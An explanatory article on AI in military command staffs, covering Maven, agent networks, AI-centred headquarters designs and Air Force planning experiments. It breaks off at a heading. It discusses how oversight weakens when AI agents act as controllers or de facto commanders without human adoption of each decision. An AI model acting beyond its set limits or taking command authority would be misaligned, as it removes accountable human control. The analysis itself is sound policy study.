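# Human and AI roles in military command: AI staff officers, augmented and uploaded commanders, and the rule against AI commanding troops

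## Command, control and staff work

Military command is one person's lawful authority to give orders to others in an armed force, together with the duty to answer for what those people do. Few commanders can use that authority alone, so a staff of officers collects information, works out plans, gives advice and writes the orders. The staff has no command authority of its own. Armed forces have begun to give parts of this work to artificial intelligence, above all to large language models (programs that have learned from large amounts of text to read, summarise and write it), while insisting that a human still commands. Whether a human does still command depends on what commanding consists of, and on how much of the work around it a machine can do before it is commanding too.

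### The terms

The U.S. Army manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) defines command as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment", a definition taken from joint doctrine, which all the American services share. Command belongs to an individual, not to a headquarters or a committee. A staff officer of the same rank as the commander may know far more about the enemy or the fuel supply but has no legal power of command to enforce an order. Commanders can delegate authority to deputies, subordinate commanders and members of the staff, but they alone remain responsible for what the unit does or fails to do.

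Control is narrower than command. It means directing forces, receiving their reports and making adjustments, in line with what the commander wants. The U.S. Army treats control as more science than art, because much of it rests on measurable things such as movement rates and supply consumption. It treats command as mainly an art and says it depends on "actions only human beings can perform", which, taken literally, excludes machines by definition.

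Armed forces usually speak of the two together, as command and control. Wikipedia's *Command and control* gives an American definition, which is the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander. It also gives an Australian one, which is a system that empowers designated personnel to exercise lawful authority and direction. An AI planning program would fit more easily into the Australian definition, as part of the system, but under both definitions people hold the authority. Australia's doctrine writers warn that not every ally will use the terms in exactly the same sense.

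An order is an instruction that a subordinate has a legal duty to carry out. Orders go out of date quickly in battle, so a commander adds a statement of intent, a few lines on the purpose of the operation and the situation it should produce. Subordinates act on the intent when the order no longer fits. Mission command relies on this practice, with the superior saying what to achieve and the subordinate choosing how. When Ulysses S. Grant planned the Union campaign of 1864, he told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and push into the country behind it. He left the method to Sherman and asked only to see his plan early.

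Mission command has German origins. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, held that no plan is certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and the German regulations of 1888 made his approach doctrine under the name Auftragstaktik. *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, in Small Wars Journal, includes a passage from his instructions saying that higher authorities should give shorter and more general orders, with each level below adding the precision it needs. Moltke also thought that a commander who keeps intervening does other people's work and takes on more tasks than he can carry out.

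### One brigade attack

Suppose a division has to cross a river, and its commander orders a brigade of about four thousand soldiers to seize a bridge by dawn in two days. The brigade follows the American procedure, which the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides into seven steps. The brigade commander, a colonel, answers to the division commander for all seven, including for a staff officer's mistake that the colonel never sees. Other people share the work of informing, advising and deciding.

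The first step is receipt of the mission. Staff sections gather maps, the division's order and information on the state of the brigade's own units for the colonel. The operations officer advises on a timetable, and the colonel decides how long the planning will take. An old rule of thumb is that a headquarters keeps a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates. Here that gives the brigade about sixteen hours to plan.

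The staff then begins mission analysis, working out what the order requires. The division has told the brigade to seize the bridge but hasn't mentioned the minefield on the approach road, so the staff has to recognize that the brigade must also clear the mines. The intelligence section studies the ground, the weather and the way the enemy fights, and maps where the defenders probably are and what they may do. Each section keeps a running estimate, a judgement of the situation in its own field. *Exercising Command and Control*, a chapter of an Army field manual, describes how staff officers develop these estimates during planning and update them throughout preparation and execution.

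A logistics officer gives information by reporting that the brigade has fuel for eighty kilometres of cross-country movement, and gives advice by adding that any approach through the southern hills will need a refuelling stop. The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes staff work in the same way, with officers taking information from their own field, working out how it affects the possible plans, and then making a recommendation.

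The colonel then decides how to state the mission and personally writes the intent. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British and Indian troops in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of operation orders had gone out in his name, but that he had written only the paragraph on intention. The colonel's intent might be to get the division across before the enemy's reserve arrives, and to finish with a crossing that no enemy gun can reach. A battalion commander who finds the bridge destroyed can then make for the ford upstream without asking.

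In the third step, the staff develops rival plans, called courses of action. It compares the strength of the two sides, generates options, places units on the map and draws each plan as a sketch with a short written statement. Plan A might go straight up the road, while Plan B goes through the hills and takes the bridge from the flank. The colonel decides which plans to develop further, but the staff's advice has the most influence at this step because the colonel never sees an option that nobody drafts.

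The fourth step is a war game on paper. Staff officers play each plan move by move, with one of them acting as the enemy, and record in a matrix what every unit does and when. They tell the colonel that the refuelling stop in Plan B adds three hours, and recommend changes to both plans. The colonel decides whether to accept them.

The staff then compares the plans, often with a second matrix. For example, it might score each plan from 1 to 5 for speed and for protection of the force, giving Plan A 5 and 2 and Plan B 3 and 5. With equal weights, Plan B wins by 8 to 7. If speed counts twice, Plan A wins by 12 to 11. The staff informs the commander with the scores and advises with a recommendation. But the commander must decide the weights, because they reflect a judgment about how many casualties to accept to save three hours.

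In the sixth step, approval, the staff recommends Plan B, but the colonel chooses Plan A because the enemy's reserve may come early, and accepts heavier losses. In the seventh step, the staff writes the order and advises on its wording, and the colonel decides whether to issue it. Once it is issued, the battalion commanders must obey it, and each begins the same procedure on a smaller scale.

### Why staffs exist, and why they grew

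Even this small attack involves more facts than one colonel can keep in mind. Armies have staffs because of this limit, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet for defence analysis. Each staff member keeps track of part of the information and passes judgements to the commander. Mission command addresses the same limit by moving some decisions down to people closer to events, because, in the words of the U.S. Army, "No single person is ever sufficiently informed to make every important decision."

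Historians usually trace the modern staff to the French armies of the 1790s, which had grown too large and too scattered for a general with a few aides to direct. Louis-Alexandre Berthier, Napoleon's chief of staff for most of the period from 1796 to 1814, gave the sections of the headquarters fixed duties and turned Napoleon's decisions into written orders for corps marching on separate roads. Napoleon did most of his own planning and wanted little advice from Berthier's staff, who kept him informed and did the paperwork. After losing to Napoleon in 1806, the Prussians built a corps of selected and trained staff officers who also planned and advised. American forces in France adopted the French system of numbered staff sections during the First World War, which is why a US brigade today has an S-2 for intelligence and an S-3 for operations.

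In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer call the American staff system a 200-year-old Napoleonic model that is too slow for modern war. The Napoleonic label fits the division of labour, but it fits the seven-step planning procedure less well because most of that procedure came later.

Headquarters have also become much bigger than Napoleon's. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, a 2025 article by a scholar and reserve officer, attributes the growth to new fields of war (air, space, information), each with its own reports and decisions. Each added specialty brings less benefit because it has to coordinate its work with all the others. Going from four sections to eight raises the number of pairs that may need to agree from six to twenty-eight. A larger staff does not reliably keep the commander better informed.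 War on the Rocks reports that the Army itself found many briefings fail to prepare the commander for a decision because the staff presents raw data instead of analysis. Large command posts are also easy to find and hit, and several proposals to redesign the staff around AI start from that danger.

### AI agents

Much staff work is reading, comparing and rewriting, which is what language models do. An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, with tools, memory and a goal, so that it can carry out several steps without a prompt for each. While a chatbot answers the logistics officer's question about fuel, an agent with the goal of keeping the fuel estimate current could read the units' reports every hour, recalculate the estimate, find that Plan B no longer works and draft a warning. The Pentagon launched a system of this general kind, Agent Network, in June 2026. War on the Rocks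 reports that it scans intelligence and operational systems continuously and turns the results into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets.

### Five roles for a machine

How close such a system comes to commanding depends on how an army uses it, and the same software can fill different roles in the same headquarters on the same day. The five roles below form an analytic scale with no official standing. Each row gives a test for whether a system has moved beyond the role in the row above.

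| Role | In the brigade's headquarters | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Works out march times from speeds and distances that an officer enters | Starting point: a person specifies both the question and the method |
| Staff assistant | Drafts the fuel estimate for the logistics officer, who checks it and submits it | Does it supply interpretation that nobody specified in advance? |
| AI staff officer | Keeps the fuel estimate itself, chooses what to report and sends the colonel recommendations | Does it do the work of the post, with no human staff officer between it and the person who adopts its output? |
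| Controller within set limits | Reroutes supply convoys during the attack, on roads and by priorities that the colonel has fixed | Do its directions take effect before a human adopts them? |
| AI commander | Gives up the bridge, orders the battalions to the ford and accepts the losses | Does it set purposes and limits itself, in orders that bind subordinates without a human adopting each one? |

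The line between an AI tool and an AI assistant is blurred, but it matters less than the line between an assistant and a staff officer. When a logistics officer submits a machine's draft, the officer is accountable to the colonel for its quality. If an AI replaces that officer, the colonel receives a recommendation for which no subordinate is accountable, and has to judge it unaided or take it on trust.

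Human staff officers often control forces as well. When an operations officer on night duty moves a company under authority the colonel has delegated, the officer is directing forces, but the colonel is still in command. By the same reasoning, a machine can control convoys, or even some weapons, without being a commander.

The last boundary, between a controller and a commander, is the hardest to draw because both act without approval for each step and a controller's limits can be wide. "Take the crossing as you judge best" sets a limit of sorts for a controller, but a superior could say the same to a subordinate commander under mission command. The two roles differ when the limits no longer fit the situation. If the bridge is destroyed, a controller has to stop and refer the matter to a human, whereas a commander makes a new plan that people must follow. The U.S. Army's rule on delegation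 also helps distinguish them. A controller works within limits set by a person who answers for what happens inside them. Some superior would still be responsible for an AI commander's decision, but would have neither made it nor set its limits. Whether the law allows anyone to give a machine that role is a separate question.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms. A human is in the loop when the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Humans are out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene in time.

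These phrases describe single decisions or types of decision, and they are poor guides to who holds command. If an automatic gun beside the captured bridge fires at incoming drones while a sergeant watches, ready to switch it off, the sergeant is on the loop. If the drones come too fast for a human to react, the sergeant is out of the loop. In both cases, the colonel who placed the gun, set its arc of fire and ordered the sergeant to turn it on still commands the brigade.

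A human can also be in the loop for every strike while an AI system commands the brigade. Suppose the system chooses the bridge as the objective, writes the intent, picks the plan and sends the battalions their orders, and a lieutenant confirms each artillery strike on a screen. The lieutenant can refuse a strike, but did not choose the objective or the risk and has no authority to change either, so the lieutenant does not command the brigade.

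Writers on military AI often stretch the phrase "human in the loop" to cover a whole headquarters. The American University article predicts that agents will automate the merging of intelligence and "even limited decision cycles", with a human still in the loop. That description would fit a colonel who weighs two plans and rejects the one the staff recommended, but it would also fit a colonel who presses a key to release an order without reading it.

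## AI as a staff officer: the tasks and the headquarters built around them

A colonel can judge only what the staff presents, so the value of human approval depends on the staff work that precedes it. AI systems can now do at least part of five staff tasks: combining intelligence reports, keeping a running estimate, developing and comparing courses of action, drafting orders, and monitoring the battle. American forces have used software for some of this work in war. The rest exists as prototypes, announcements and proposals, some of them for headquarters with far fewer people.

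### The work, task by task

The software works much the same way for all five tasks. A language model's training doesn't include this morning's fuel reports, so a program first searches the headquarters' files for relevant passages and adds them to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then writes its answer from that material. An agent can run ordinary software for distances, routes and arithmetic, and copy the result into its draft. Errors can come from false or missing data, a search that turns up the wrong passage, or a model that fills a gap with something plausible.

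Suppose the brigade's intelligence section has to find the guns that cover the bridge. Drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted radio traffic and written reports arrive in different formats. Computer-vision models mark possible guns and vehicles in the video and images, and a language model searches the written reports for mentions of the same places. Together they produce one map with labelled objects and a summary. An analyst confirms or rejects the labels, and the intelligence officer adopts the assessment. The Pentagon's main software for this work is the Maven Smart System. It drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, has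 said that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

Combining reports into one picture can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If two reports rest on the same drone footage, a summary may count one sighting as two. The enemy can also use decoys and false radio signals, and War on the Rocks warns that a headquarters with too few analysts left would only process the deception faster.

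A logistics officer's fuel estimate uses inputs such as each battalion's stocks, consumption rates, road conditions and the plan. The agent turns these into a new estimate, which the logistics officer adopts, or the colonel does if the agent fills the post alone. The typical failure is old data that looks current. Suppose a battalion reports 20,000 litres at noon, then loses its radio while burning 1,500 litres an hour. At six in the evening it has 11,000 litres left, but an estimate based on the last report still shows 20,000. A clerk who has spent the afternoon trying to reach the battalion knows the figure is old, but an agent will flag it only if its designers made it track the age of each number.

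Developing courses of action takes more interpretation. The inputs are the mission, the colonel's intent, the ground, the enemy estimate and the brigade's own strength. A language model can draft several plans in minutes, and a simulation can then test each one for time, fuel and likely losses. The colonel receives a ranked list with reasons and chooses. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a hypothetical agent called Niner+ that serves the commander of a battlegroup of 600 to 1,200 soldiers and simulates each plan tens of thousands of times. If all those runs share a wrong assumption about where the enemy keeps its reserve, they will all be wrong in the same way. War on the Rocks reports that in a trial at Nellis Air Force Base, experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the machine's options unworkable.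 The ranking can also hide a choice about how much each factor counts. The colonel's Plan A beat Plan B only when speed counted twice, so if the software's designers set the weights, they have made part of the colonel's decision.

Once the colonel has chosen a plan, the operations section turns a sketch and a few sentences into an order with annexes for artillery, engineers, supply and communications. A model given the approved plan, the list of units and the standard format can produce a full draft, which the operations officer checks and the colonel issues. Mistakes such as a grid reference with two digits swapped, or a supply annex still based on Plan B, are easy to miss because the draft is written in correct military prose. Omissions are even harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to notice. In The Cove's scenario, the human commander still drafts the statement of intent,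 the one paragraph that Slim wrote himself, and Niner+ checks it against the higher headquarters' orders.

During the attack, an agent can compare reports of positions, losses and enemy movements with the timetable. It alerts the duty operations officer, often with a suggested adjustment, and the officer acts on the alert or wakes the colonel. Niner+ would also watch for its own commander's habits, such as pushing tanks too far ahead of their supplies. If there are too many alerts, the duty officer stops reading them. Departing from the plan can also be the right decision. A battalion that leaves its route to use an unguarded ford is following the principles of mission command, but a program that measures it against the timetable will report a delay. An agent that sends its adjustments straight to the units is acting as a controller.

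### Maven in war

Maven has by far the strongest record of real use among the systems in American headquarters. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the American data company Palantir now supplies the software. In the Pentagon's public demonstration, a user clicks on an object that a vision model has detected, marks it as a target, and compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

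CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. In May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Congress that the total was more than 13,000. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) also claims that Maven cut the time to synchronize targeting in the region from weeks to hours. These figures show that staffs relied on Maven in combat and worked very quickly with it, but not how many targets they identified correctly.

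They also concern a narrow kind of planning. When Stanley told viewers of the demonstration that Maven had produced a "course of action", he meant a weapon matched to a target, which is much less than a plan for a brigade. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official complained that people who saw the video concluded AI was running the war, which the official said was untrue. The official also suspected that a rushed expansion had left security flaws.

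Exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024 suggest that AI can reduce the staff needed for targeting. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of about 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Even if that estimate is generous, the reduction is large. But the assessment compares an exercise with a war, and it covers only finding and striking urgent targets. It does not show that 20 people could also supply a corps, plan its next operation and deal with its allies.

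Maven is now spreading into that other work. All of the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, use it. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley's office is adding supply, readiness and budget data, partly because the war with Iran showed that there was no good way to plan against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. European Command has built a new shared map of operations on Maven to replace its old one. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October 2026. It had already replaced its manual process for situation reports, routine staff work that occupies a junior officer every evening, with a Maven application, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

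Allied use is harder to judge from American accounts. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users. Stanley describes another shared system, Sky Blue, through which the United States, NATO and the European Union coordinate training and military aid for Ukraine, but it is a data-sharing system, not an AI staff. Defense One reports that the Pentagon is also working with its closest intelligence partners, including Britain, and with "a few" NATO members on what they need.

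### Agents with posts, and agents on order

Agent Network, the system that turns intelligence into options for commanders, is at a much earlier stage. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, contains no test results. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) plans to start with a framework for agents, with the first targeting agents following "within the first year". (The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, Newsroom America reports.) The first uses will be decision-making and predictive targeting, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk, and units will draw agents from one common network instead of each building its own. This would make agents easier to check, but it would also spread a faulty one to every headquarters that uses the network.

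Thunderforge, another Pentagon planning project, uses agents to help with plans and simulations at Pacific and European Commands. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, while specialist programmers took weeks. This is a vendor's claim, since the account summarises promotional material for a publication by Scale AI, which sells such systems.

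GenAI.mil has far more users and much more routine tasks. The website gives military personnel and civilian employees access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and has since added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok. Fortune (2026) reports that it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million by the end of August 2026. According to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the ChatGPT version is for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning and logistics. A brigade could therefore use it to plan a training week but not a real attack on a bridge.

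Users can also build their own agents on the site. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that users made more than 100,000 agents in under five weeks, for jobs such as drafting after-action reports. Stanley told Congress in May that the site had deployed over 60,000 agents, and in June CDAO (2026) put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Officials may be counting different things, and it is hard to tell from these counts how much staff work the agents do.

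Reports from individual units are more useful. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that a team working in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The team also built a tool that cut the time needed for a spot report, a short message about something just observed, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the team's leader and measure time, not accuracy. At the same event, Garrett Lee, who sells security software to governments, described a risk that comes with this speed. An agent with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans could work out which units will be least ready in two months. That forecast might be more sensitive than any document the agent used, but no one would have classified it.

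Army Cyber Command has gone furthest in giving agents the posts of a human team. Its Task Force Lexington began in April 2026 with a few roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. It has since "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support, though this does not mean the full team is operating yet. Each agent has the same work role as a human, and the command trains it much as it trains soldiers. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* relays the account of this training given by the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. Agents first practise in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network where mistakes do no harm. They then start as "basic" operators with few permissions, and human operators check their work and retrain them before granting more permissions.

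Ceder reports in Military Times that a governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised and which still need a person. Eubank said in October that all work still had a human in the loop, and that every machine team checked in with its human team daily. Because people check their output, these agents are in effect staff assistants, even though they hold staff officers' posts. Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If so, the people checking the work can't repeat all of the analysis at that pace, so they must check samples, or check conclusions without the work behind them.

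The Army's next project, Project Griffin, would go beyond staff work. Its agents would respond to intrusions on Army networks within limits that a human operator has set (MeriTalk, 2026). In October the Army was about to award the first contracts. A Griffin agent that cuts off an infected computer without asking would be a controller within set limits. Some officers already think of agents in this way, and Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants people to treat them as subordinates.

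### Three designs for a staff

Most of these systems fit into headquarters that keep their old sections. Jensen and Strohmeyer instead offer three designs for a staff built around AI agents from the start. Each draws on a sociologist's theory of how people form networks or produce knowledge, but in practice the designs differ in how many people remain and who settles disagreements.

The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections, such as intelligence, artillery and logistics, but gives each an agent and far fewer people. If the intelligence team and its agent conclude that the enemy will counterattack from the north, that conclusion goes directly to the artillery agent, which begins planning fires and checking them against ammunition stocks. Human experts review the results before the commander sees them. This is the largest of the three staffs and the easiest to recognise, though much of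 its coordination happens between machines, where a section chief may not see it. If the artillery and logistics agents make conflicting plans, the design has no clear rule for which one outranks the other. The proposal warns of "disconnected actions" and notes that jamming the links between agents would break the system.

The Relational Staff replaces the human sections with clusters of agents. Each cluster has its own intelligence, artillery and logistics agents, runs whole planning cycles in seconds, and competes with the others. A human "switcher", probably the commander, tells one cluster to plan a defence of the ground and another to plan an early artillery strike on the enemy's preparations, then chooses between the plans. This staff needs the fewest people and has the shortest chain of authority, from the agents to one person. But it depends on that one person, and a commander without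 enough experience will ask the clusters the wrong questions. Jensen and Strohmeyer also expect China to target the few qualified switchers with blackmail and assassination, perhaps before a war begins.

The competition between clusters may also be weaker than it appears. The designers suggest adjusting how much each cluster's output varies and giving the clusters different books and historical cases to draw on. But if the clusters all run on the same language model, they share its training and probably many of its mistakes. Two human planners can also share a blind spot, especially if they attended the same staff college, but they don't share all their training as copies of one model do.

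The Adaptive Staff organises people by process. A small team, between the other two in size, works with a planning agent, while operations agents keep revising the plan as reports come in on supplies, readiness and the enemy. People still make the decisions, but because planning never finishes, it is hard to say what the commander has approved. Suppose the colonel accepts Plan A at midnight, and by three the agents have changed two routes, the artillery timings and the order in which the battalions cross. If every change needs the colonel's approval, the staff loses the speed it was built for. If none does, the agents are controlling the brigade, within limits the colonel may never have stated. The paper calls for explicit thresholds for decisions, and in this design much of the commander's authority would depend on them.

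Jensen and Strohmeyer conclude that the Adaptive Staff is best, but their evidence is thin. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to assess how each staff would cope with a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. The Adaptive Staff scored 4.39 on average, against 3.90 for the Relational and 3.59 for the Networked. The difference was statistically significant, but this shows only that the models rated one description higher fairly consistently, not that a headquarters built that way would win. About ten experienced officers discussed the results in each of three workshops, and Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative". The scores also compare the new designs only with one another, so they don't show whether any of them would beat the present staff. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, and one of its authors works for Scale AI, as the report page discloses.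 Neither fact makes the designs bad. The main recommendation, a long series of experiments with rival staffs, is sensible because nobody has yet run them.

### Whom to cut

A War on the Rocks article proposes using AI to shrink the headquarters, with the deepest cuts among staff who produce information and the smallest among those with the experience to challenge it. AI would first take over collecting data and assembling briefing slides, which take many hours but little judgement. It would then take on intelligence synthesis and the drafting of plans, with officers questioning the analysis instead of building it. Commanders would still make decisions about risk. The article criticises the easier course of giving every section an AI assistant and leaving the organisation as it is, and recommends that the Pentagon test a smaller staff at one headquarters.

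The military case for smaller headquarters is that big command posts get hit. Jensen makes this case in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven’t changed much*, citing a site in Ukraine known as the "Graveyard of Command Posts", where static Russian headquarters made easy targets. A smaller staff needs fewer tents, vehicles and radios, but its AI agents need computers, electricity and usually a data link. The Cove describes a battlegroup headquarters of ten to fifteen staff with laptops and generators, and warns that a link between a commander at the front and an agent elsewhere could give away the commander's position. The Pentagon wants to send the computing forward. Stanley plans portable "data centers in a box" that draw up to a megawatt each, though some will be much smaller. A megawatt is roughly what several hundred homes use, and providing it would take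 large generators and a steady supply of fuel. Whether an AI staff is harder to find depends on this equipment as much as on the number of officers.

A second objection is that some of the officers who seem unnecessary in a large staff serve as backups. If a shell kills the head of the intelligence section, a deputy who has followed the same reports can take over within minutes. A section of one officer and an AI agent has no deputy. War on the Rocks accepts this and calls for enough people to survive a severed link or the loss of a section chief in a crisis. But keeping those extra officers, who will seem unnecessary until the system fails, reduces the savings from a smaller staff.

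AI staff officers that run on the same model can all fail at once, which human staff usually don't. Maven's language tools have run on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as admitting that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and couldn't easily switch. With AI staff officers, a contract dispute could deprive a headquarters of its whole planning staff, and even a successful replacement would give the colonel a new adviser whose habits nobody in the headquarters knows.

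Human staff may also lose influence before they lose their jobs. The Cove describes a hypothetical young intelligence captain who has known the commander for a few weeks and disagrees with Niner+, an AI agent that has worked with the commander for years. The commander will probably side with the agent, and after this happens a few times the captain may stop objecting. That would defeat the purpose of the War on the Rocks proposal, which keeps human officers on the staff to challenge the machine.

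Relying on AI agents can also erode a staff's skills. The Cove says a commander's intuition comes from study, repeated practice and lessons from success and failure, and it uses the term "cognitive debt" for what is lost each time an agent does the practising. A staff that never plans by hand will be slow and frightened when the network goes down, like soldiers who always navigate by satellite and suddenly have to use a map. Armies can partly address this by switching the system off often and without warning during exercises. This takes time, and a commander under pressure to show faster planning will be tempted to skip it.

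Switching the system off won't help officers who never learned to plan. War on the Rocks would keep experienced officers who can spot a weak assumption in a polished plan, but many of them learned to do so by producing the estimates and slides that agents would now produce. Jensen and Strohmeyer recognise the danger that agents will remove the value of "the painful planning process". They propose teaching officers more history, statistics and computer science, and having them build agents in class and test them in war games. Simulations could even give a lieutenant more practice than the old system did, with dozens of river crossings in a month instead of one a year.

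How much would be lost depends on what junior staff work teaches. Much of it is formatting, which teaches nothing about tactics. But a lieutenant who adds up the fuel reports every night also learns that one battalion always rounds up, that another reports late when it is in trouble, and that a road marked as good on the map is impassable after rain. A war game will teach these things only if its designers know to include them. By The Cove's estimate, a battlegroup commander has around twenty years' experience, so an army that gives its lieutenants' staff work to agents in 2026 will not see the effect on its battlegroup commanders until the mid-2040s.

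## How AI staff work has performed in tests

An army might accept that its lieutenants get less practice if AI did their staff work faster and at least as well. Tests since 2025 leave little doubt that AI is faster, but there is less evidence on the quality of its work, and most of that evidence comes from people who ran the tests or took part in them.

### The sprints at Nellis

The US Air Force has published the most figures, from a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each sprint, software companies spend about two weeks building a planning tool and testing it with military staff. A squadron from Nellis Air Force Base hosts the sprints in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. For the third one, in September 2025, six companies and a team of the squadron's programmers worked with American, Canadian and British battle managers, who assign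 aircraft and weapons to tasks during an air battle. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

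Henley doesn't say who judged the plans, what standard they used or how many plans there were. War on the Rocks explains "viable and tactically valid" as whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. If that reading is right, the score measures whether a plan meets a minimum standard. In the bridge attack, Plans A and B were both viable, and the colonel still had to decide how many casualties three hours were worth. A viable plan can also do exactly what the enemy expects.

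The 97% is also hard to interpret without the number of plans tested. If the best tool produced 33 plans, a single failure would give it 97%, and the next 33 might easily contain three failures. Even if the 97% is accurate, a commander who receives ten options has about a one in four chance that at least one won't work, assuming the errors are independent.

The 97% also covers only the best of seven tools, while the 48% covers the human plans as a group. Henley gives no scores for the other six tools. Selecting the best tool after the test overstates AI performance, just as reporting only the best human crew would overstate human performance.

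Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several more reasons for caution. Humans and machines both received about 20 pages of documents, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company behind the best tool had first standardized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written passages into a form its software could use. The people had to work from the raw documents, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered what they had read. Most of them knew air operations but not the space, naval or electronic warfare in the scenario, and one was a junior airman with two years' training. They also worked without their usual networks and data, which are classified.

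The 48% score came from people working outside their training on unfamiliar equipment, who would presumably do better at their normal jobs. Ohlund designed the test this way to put the operators under stress. Officers at war do face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and a tool that retains every page would help them. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if an air force's planners had the right training and well-organized spreadsheets.

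### More plans than anyone can read

The two earlier sprints used simpler tasks. In the first, according to AFCEA, an American association for military communications specialists, battle managers worked through a scenario without help and then through similar scenarios with the new tools. Their average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Because everyone worked without the tools first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Giving half the crews the tools first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools.

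In the second sprint, in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon or combination of weapons for a target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many options per minute. Ohlund said the tools in the same sprint were 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many solutions, so the two officers were evidently counting different things.

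Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. That is about 300 per problem, and an officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours for a single problem. In practice, the officer reads the top of the list, so the software's ranking largely determines which solution the officer chooses.

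Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people did. Claude was less positive, saying the AI plans weren't necessarily viable. The faults were subtle, such as failing to pick the right kind of sensor for the weather. One company's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time, though Ohlund said fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Such a fault is quick to fix once found, but until then it makes about a fifth of the plans invalid in every headquarters that uses the tool.

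The sprints could expose only some mistakes about weather, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather in the 2025 series. People added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand.

Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. In May 2026 a larger experiment joined three of the steps. The software recommended what could be done about a target, ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and then added the support the best choices needed. Tools from different companies passed results to each other through a program that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could do five or six in that time with the software. The team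 had also had a week of practice, during which the developers sat behind them and made changes.

The quality of the joined-up plans is still unclear. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing, and described the early trend in terms of speed. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that after another sprint, which the Air Force announced in September, officials talked about the operators' mental workload and faster procurement.

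Accuracy at each step matters more when a tool does several steps in a row. Suppose a tool gets each step right 97% of the time, and an error at any step makes the final plan wrong. If the errors are independent, the tool gets three steps in a row right about 91% of the time, and all 13 only about 67%. Officers can check the work between steps and catch some of the errors, but then planning moves only as fast as they can read.

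### Three brigade orders

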